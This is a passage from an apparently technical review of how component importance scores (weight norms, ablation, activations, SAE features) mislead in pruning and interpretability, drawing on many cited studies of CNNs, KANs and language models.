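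Huang and colleagues explain this with an assumption about trained weights. They treat the filters in a layer as independent draws from a roughly Gaussian distribution centred on zero, in which the weights have nearly equal variances and are mostly uncorrelated. For a filter $F$ with $d$ weights of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average norms are then

$$\mathbb E\|F\|_1=\sigma d\sqrt{2/\pi},\qquad \mathbb E\|F\|_2\approx\sigma\sqrt d .$$

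The ratio of the two depends only on $d$, which is the same for every filter in a layer. The geometric median lies close to zero, so a filter's distance from the median nearly equals the filter's L2 norm.

A nearly constant ratio doesn't quite prove that the rankings agree, because under the same assumption each norm also becomes nearly the same for every filter, in relative terms, as $d$ grows. But if all the weights are independent Gaussians with the same variance, the correlation between the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm equals the correlation between $|w|$ and $w^2$ for a single weight $w$, which is about 0.94 whatever the size of the filter. This fits the values that Huang and colleagues observed.

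They checked four consequences of the assumption across many networks and tasks, and most layers passed. Those that failed were mainly early layers with few filters. One such layer, in the classifier VGG-16, had 64 filters. Widening it to 256 made it pass and raised the correlations between scores. The assumption can also fail in a network that hasn't finished training.

Scores of different types agreed much less. In some layers, most of the correlations between weight norms, gradient-based scores and activation-based scores were below 0.7. In other layers, one of the gradient-based scores agreed closely with the weight norms. A single correlation for a whole network would hide this variation.

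Even the L1 and L2 norms can disagree when filters from different layers are ranked together. Suppose layer A's filters have 100 weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, and layer B's have 400 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average L2 norm is 1 in both layers, but the average L1 norm is 8 in A and 16 in B. Pruning by L1 across both layers would remove A's filters first, while pruning by L2 would remove filters from both. Huang and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in VGG-16 but not in ResNet-56.

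*Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) reports that plain magnitude pruning and CHITA, which it uses to represent the state of the art, remove almost the same individual weights, whereas random pruning removes very different ones. This supports the finding of similarity, but not the Gaussian explanation for it.

### What retraining hides

Many pruning studies retrain the network before measuring its accuracy, which makes good and bad scores look alike. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, deleted half of the filters in every convolutional layer of VGG-16, retraining after each layer and again at the end. Before pruning, the network classified 69 per cent of test images correctly. The table shows the percentage after pruning for four of the methods they compared.

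| Filters chosen by | Final retraining on a tenth of the data | Final retraining on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 59.3 | 67.6 |
| Random | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| Mean activation | 57.0 | 66.6 |
| Gradient size | 54.3 | 66.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of the seven methods shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3 when the final retraining used all the data. On ResNet-50, random pruning was slightly better than the L1 norm at every level tested.

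Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy right after pruning each layer. Random pruning reduced accuracy no more than pruning by the scores did, except in the first four layers, where pruning by the L1 norm reduced it less. But they had already retrained the network after pruning the later layers, so this wasn't a test of removal without retraining.

Gutknecht and colleagues derive an equation that helps explain the recovery. Let $X_j$ be the output of the removed neuron, $X_{-j}$ the outputs of the others in its layer, and $Y$ the correct label. Replacing $X_j$ with a constant raises the prediction error, in bits, by

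$$\underbrace{I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})}_{\text{information lost}}+\underbrace{D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}}}_{\text{change in mismatch}}.$$

The first term is the information about the label that only neuron $j$ provided. (Here $I$ denotes mutual information, not data-weighted importance.) The mismatch $D$ measures how far the network's predictions fall short of the best ones possible from that layer's outputs. Retraining the later layers can reduce the mismatch but can't restore the lost information. Retraining the earlier layers as well can restore it, because the remaining neurons can learn to provide it.

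A network's error right after pruning can be a poor guide to its accuracy after retraining. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) pruned random sets of filters, recorded the error on the training data, retrained each network and measured its test accuracy. They compared the two measures using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If lower error before retraining meant higher accuracy afterwards, the correlation would be clearly negative. It was 0.02 for ResNet-56, 0.01 for VGG-19 and 0.19 for ResNet-18. But in a tiny MNIST network with 20 per cent of one layer's filters removed, it was between −0.60 and −0.76.

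The results for the larger networks come from random sets, which may all do similar damage, so they don't rule out an advantage for a carefully chosen set. Feng and colleagues note that scores based on estimated damage still beat magnitude in methods that don't retrain.

Training a new classifier on the selected neurons can hide differences in a similar way. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict parts of speech from neurons of the language model BERT. With 30 neurons, accuracy was 81 per cent for random neurons and 91 to 95 per cent for selected ones. The gap was smaller with 100 neurons, where accuracy was 92 per cent for random neurons and 95 to 98 per cent for selected ones.

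### A procedure for comparing two scores

The following test compares two scores on one trained network, for example $R$ and $I$ on a KAN.

1. Take one layer at a time and keep the results separate. In a KAN, also compare the edges that feed the same node, since they share a downstream gradient.
2. Choose the replacement value before looking at any results. Mean ablation suits $R$ and zero ablation suits $I$, so a comparison of the two should include both. Don't retrain.
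3. Compute both scores for every component in the layer. If one score is available for only some of them, restrict both rankings to those components, to avoid the prefilter problem in Mysore's comparison.
4. Remove components individually and measure the damage. If there are too many, draw a random sample. With 400 components, chance correlations mostly stay within 0.1 of zero. Report each score's Spearman correlation with the damage, and the correlation between the two scores.
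5. Fix $k$ and report the overlap between the two top-$k$ sets and between the two bottom-$k$ sets, next to the overlap expected by chance.
6. Run a deletion test on each of these sets, using at least 19 random sets of $k$ components from the same layer as controls. If a score is no better than chance, its top set has only a one-in-twenty probability of doing more damage than all 19.
7. Repeat the test on several networks trained from different starting points. If the aim is a smaller network that will be retrained anyway, also retrain each pruned version for the same number of steps and compare them again.

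If two bottom-$k$ sets overlap little but do similar damage, one can test them further by deleting both together. If each set alone raises the error by 0.01, a joint rise of about 0.02 suggests that the network needed few of these components, while a rise of 0.5 means that each set could compensate for the loss of the other. In both cases, each set is safe to delete on its own, so for pruning one might as well use whichever score takes less computation.

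## When a high or low score misleads about what a component does

Even a score that perfectly predicted how much worse the network gets without a component would not show what the component does. That depends on which inputs change the component's output and how those changes affect the network's output. For example, two edges with equal $I$ might carry a daily temperature cycle and a correction for storms, and we could not tell from $R$ or $I$ which was which.

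People often go from the first claim to the second by looking at a high-ranked component's curve, its weights or the inputs that activate it most. Any of these can lead to the wrong conclusion, and the score is sometimes wrong too.

### The learned curve on a KAN edge

KANs make this step tempting because one can plot every edge function. Mysore tested whether the plotted shape matters by deleting an edge's spline and keeping its SiLU term. For the 20 edges with the widest ranges on Weather, this raised the error by 38 millionths, while setting the same edges to zero raised it by 91 millionths. Mysore gives the ratio as 41 per cent. On ETTh1 the ratio was 6 per cent, but it compares two tiny changes in error.

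The 41 per cent is more reliable, but it is not the spline's share of the edge's work. Write one edge's output as $b+s$, the SiLU term plus the spline, and suppose that the downstream slope $g$ is constant and that damage is the average squared change in the forecast. Then spline removal does damage $g^2\,\mathbb E[s^2]$, while zeroing does

$$g^2\,\mathbb E[(b+s)^2]=g^2\big(\mathbb E[b^2]+2\,\mathbb E[bs]+\mathbb E[s^2]\big).$$

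Depending on the middle term, the same 41 per cent can go with very different effects of removing only the SiLU term. If $\mathbb E[bs]$ is zero, removing that term would do the other 59 per cent of the damage. If $b$ is always a fixed positive multiple of $s$, the spline supplies 64 per cent of the output (since $0.64^2=0.41$), and removing the SiLU term would do only 13 per cent. The ratio can also exceed 100 per cent. With $s=2$ and $b=-1.9$, removing the spline does 400 times as much damage as zeroing the whole edge. Removing only the SiLU term would distinguish these cases, but Mysore does not include that intervention.

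$R$ can overstate how much the learned shape matters, because it measures the whole curve. On a grid from −1 to 1, a SiLU term with weight $w_b$ has a range of exactly $|w_b|$, even if the spline is flat. Removing the spline exposes this error. An edge with a striking curve can also hardly matter. For example, Mysore deleted S-shaped and oscillating edges from the Weather network with almost no effect.

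### How much comes from the highest activations

Researchers often describe a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and naming what those inputs have in common. Like $R$, this method relies on extremes.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect such inputs account for. They zeroed each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time, and recorded the effect on every image in a validation set. An image's impact $J$ is the average of two changes, the accuracy lost and the prediction error added, each as a fraction of the model's total. They then ordered the images from highest to lowest activation and computed the share of the impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ of the $n$ images:

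$$\mathrm{TI}(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i\le\beta n}|J(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i\le n}|J(x_{(i)})|}.$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10 per cent would account for 10 per cent of the impact.

| Images with the highest activation | First layer | Last group of layers | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
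| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2 per cent has almost eight times the average impact, but there are too few such images to account for much of the total. Two of the description methods that Oikarinen and Weng discuss use only the top 15 and top 100 images respectively, so each leaves out more than 98 per cent of the impact. The figures include both harmful and helpful effects because the formula uses absolute values. They also depend on ranking images by a channel's average activation over the whole picture, which gives a low rank to an image with a strong response in only one small area.

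In range-based ranking, a rare peak can make $R$ too high. Grouping ablation results by activation level exposes this by showing which levels produce the effect. On a KAN edge, one could cap the curve at, say, the 90th percentile of its outputs on data and measure the change in the model's error. If the error barely changes, the peak that sets $R$ is unimportant.

A neuron can be hard to describe because it can respond to different things at different activation levels. Channel 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the images that activate it most would call it a snow detector. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its activations on all the images. They test a description by replacing the neuron's real activations with the ones the description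 predicts. Their descriptions score more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

### Large values that hardly vary

Language models contain an extreme version of the offset in edge D from the earlier four-edge example. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies individual numbers in a model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. It defines a massive activation as a number whose size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA-2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers at a given layer, of which at most four are massive. These occur at two fixed places in the vector, for the first token and for the first full stop or line break. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 (standard deviation 141) and the second largest averaged −1,507 (standard deviation 83).

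When Sun and colleagues set these four numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69.0 to 36.8 per cent. Accuracy was 68.9 per cent when they set the same numbers to their means instead, and zeroing four numbers of median size did no harm.

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. They computed the means on one collection of text and applied them to others, so the replacement values contained no information about the test passages. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

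| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

All six models have activations that meet the definition, but zeroing them ruins some models and hardly affects others. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would be ruined. The damage tends to be worse in models whose values rise abruptly in the first few layers, stay constant, and fall abruptly near the end, but there are exceptions.

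A score based on activation size would rank these numbers first in every model. That rank is right for zero ablation in Mistral-7B but much too high for zero ablation in Gemma-3-12B. It is too high for mean ablation in all of the models.

Subtracting the mean doesn't fully correct the score. A standard deviation of 141 is only 5.5 per cent of the mean, but it is still hundreds of times the size of a typical activation, so a score based on range or spread would also rank these values near the top. Mean ablation is still harmless, probably because each layer normalises its input vector by dividing it by its overall size. Both large values vary by 5.5 per cent, which suggests that they grow and shrink together, and normalisation removes most of this shared change.

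Activation times gradient can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a layer divides the vector (1,000, 1) by its length, so the second output is 0.001. Setting the first entry to zero raises the second output to 1, a change of 0.999. But the gradient of the second output with respect to the first entry is only −0.000001, so activation times gradient predicts a change of 0.001, about a thousand times too small. This is saturation again, and averaging the gradient along the path to zero would fix it. If the first entry varies only between 950 and 1,050, the second output stays between 0.00095 and 0.00105, so mean ablation has almost no effect.

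Comparing zero and mean ablation shows that the model depends on the massive activation's value, but that this value carries almost no information about the input, like a constant offset on a KAN edge. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) supports this reading for a newer model, Qwen3-4B. It reports that the vector containing the massive activation keeps nearly the same direction and size across inputs. Qwen3-4B does not add a fixed marker at the start of the text, so this constancy can't simply come from always receiving the same first token.

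Sun and colleagues examined attention to find out what the constant is for. Once massive activations appear, later tokens attend mostly to the tokens that hold them, which adds nearly the same vector to every token. A version of GPT-2 that they trained with explicit constants in its attention layers did not develop massive activations. This result is much stronger evidence about the role of these values than any ranking could be.

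### Large weights that act through normalisation

Normalisation can also hide a neuron's effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines a group of neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have unusually large output weights but barely change the score of any particular word. Training penalises large weights, so it is unlikely to keep them unless they are useful.

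The model's last two steps explain this. A final normalisation subtracts the average entry of the residual stream and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. The unembedding matrix then turns the resulting 768 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens. About a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on those scores, and these neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output increases $\sigma$, which shrinks the scores. If $\sigma$ doubles, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three words become 2, 1 and 0. The first word remains the most likely, but its probability falls from 87 to 67 per cent. Researchers call these neurons entropy neurons, because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible words.

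Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by mean-ablating neurons in two ways. They first let $\sigma$ change, which measures the total effect, and then held it at its original value, which measures only the direct effect on the word scores. The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. The researchers also found entropy neurons in models from several other families, including LLaMA-2-7B.

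A data-free score that multiplies a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, like the word ranking that Yu and Ananiadou tested, will be too low for neurons that control confidence. The plain weight norm correctly ranks these neurons high, although it failed in Yu and Ananiadou's own test. But it doesn't show that they control confidence. A deletion test that counts correct answers will also underrate them, because removing one rarely changes the top word. Prediction error or entropy is a better measure here.

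Even the average change in prediction error can hide what such a neuron does, because increases and decreases partly cancel. Stolfo and colleagues took one of the strongest, neuron 2378, and lowered its activation to the mean wherever it was above the mean. This slightly reduced the error where the model was right and increased it where the model was confidently wrong. The researchers therefore average absolute changes instead. In text that repeats an earlier passage, where the model becomes very confident, the same intervention reduced entropy by up to 70 per cent.

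A component's weights can suggest the opposite of its actual role. Stolfo and colleagues also describe neurons that move predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. Raising the activation of one such neuron in the model Pythia-410M moves predictions closer to those frequencies, although its weights suggest the opposite because they lower the scores of common words and raise those of rare ones. The model on average gives common words more probability than their frequency justifies, and the neuron corrects this. Measuring the distance between predictions and word frequencies with and without the neuron revealed this effect.

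### Responding to a concept and producing it

A component can respond to a concept without making the model generate text about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured these two properties separately for features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by adding together a few directions from a large collection. Each direction is a feature, which researchers can score, remove or strengthen individually. Steering means strengthening a feature while the model generates text.

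Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's output weights promote most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list. The output score measures what happens when one greatly strengthens the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,":

$$S_{\text{out}}=\Big(1-\frac{r'}{V}\Big)p'-\Big(1-\frac{r}{V}\Big)p .$$

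Here $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list before the change, $p'$ and $r'$ are the same quantities after the change, and $V$ is the vocabulary size.

A feature in Gemma-2-2B can have a high input score and a low output score, or the reverse. A layer 8 feature that activates on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Steering it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produces fluent sentences about hair.

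Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, so a description based on what activates a feature usually overstates how much the feature makes the model produce that concept, especially in early layers. But a feature with a low output score can still be important, because later layers may use it for something other than promoting its own words. Researchers can test whether the model relies on a feature by removing it, since steering only shows what the feature can produce.

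Selecting features by output score improves steering, but by less than the headline figure of two to three times. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, selecting with the best threshold gave a score of 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.191 in the benchmark's original results. But when Arad and colleagues reran the test without selecting features, they got 0.293, so selection itself raised the score by a factor of about 1.9. In layer 31, selection raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470, a factor of only 1.2.

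### Descriptions from weights and from examples

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two usual ways to describe a feature. In one, a language model writes the description from the texts that activate the feature most. In the other, the model is given only the tokens that the feature's weights promote or suppress most. Finding these tokens requires one matrix multiplication and no data.

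Each description was tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. For the output test, a judge model read three sets of text, one produced by steering the feature and two by steering random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

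| Test | Components | From top activations | From weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| Input | MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.6% | 71.2% |

Each source better described the side of the component it comes from, and combining them usually worked best. In a comparison of 100 features with descriptions that had passed both tests, the two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features and had no clear relation for 13 per cent. For most of the rest, one description was broader than the other or the two described different aspects of the same feature. One feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", a link that either description alone would miss.

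Weights can also reveal components that a data-dependent score rates at zero. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29 per cent of the features appear "dead", meaning they never activate on the reference dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new inputs from the words that such features promote or suppress, and activated 62 per cent of the dead features they tested in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in MLP layers. For the features that activated, zero is still the correct importance on the original dataset, but it is too low as a measure across all possible inputs. However, many of the successful inputs were a single token after a start marker, which real users may never type.

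### Effects that change with the context

Some components matter a lot but have no single effect to describe. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and recorded the change in all the word scores each time, as a vector $\Delta^{(i)}$ for context $i$. One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of $n$ contexts:

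$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos\big(\Delta^{(i)},\Delta^{(k)}\big).$$

A similarity near 1 between a feature's effects in different contexts means that the feature affects the same words in the same way everywhere. A feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text can have a similarity of zero, because removing it lowers the model's score for "apple" in one context and for "car" in another. An importance score that averages the size of the effect would still correctly rank this feature high.

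The researchers looked for such features in only one layer of one model, Gemma-2-2B, using tasks that involve copying words, applying rules stated in the prompt, or translating. On one task, removing nine selected features together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing nine equally active features left it at 94 per cent on average. But of the 239 features selected across all tasks and three kinds of SAE, only three had effects in one consistent direction. Another three had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of these categories. Features selected for facts about cities showed low-dimensional structure more often, in about 19 per cent of the 10,632 cases with enough data, but only 25 cases had a single consistent direction.

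The strength of an intervention can also change what a component appears to do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples are disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Moderate strengthening of the feature replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although one would expect it to produce more of them. Only a minority of these answers were fully coherent, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. In Gemma-2-2B, the answers stayed coherent during a similar switch to a collective "we". Testing a range of strengths exposes this problem, which a single steering test can miss.

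Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found three features in Qwen3-1.7B that looked harmless to suppress one at a time, as redundant components often do. When they suppressed all three together, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre turned into sentences full of placeholder words. A strict detector found such text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they changed the model's activations by the same amount in random directions. The features were labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos, which gave no reason to expect recipes to depend on them.
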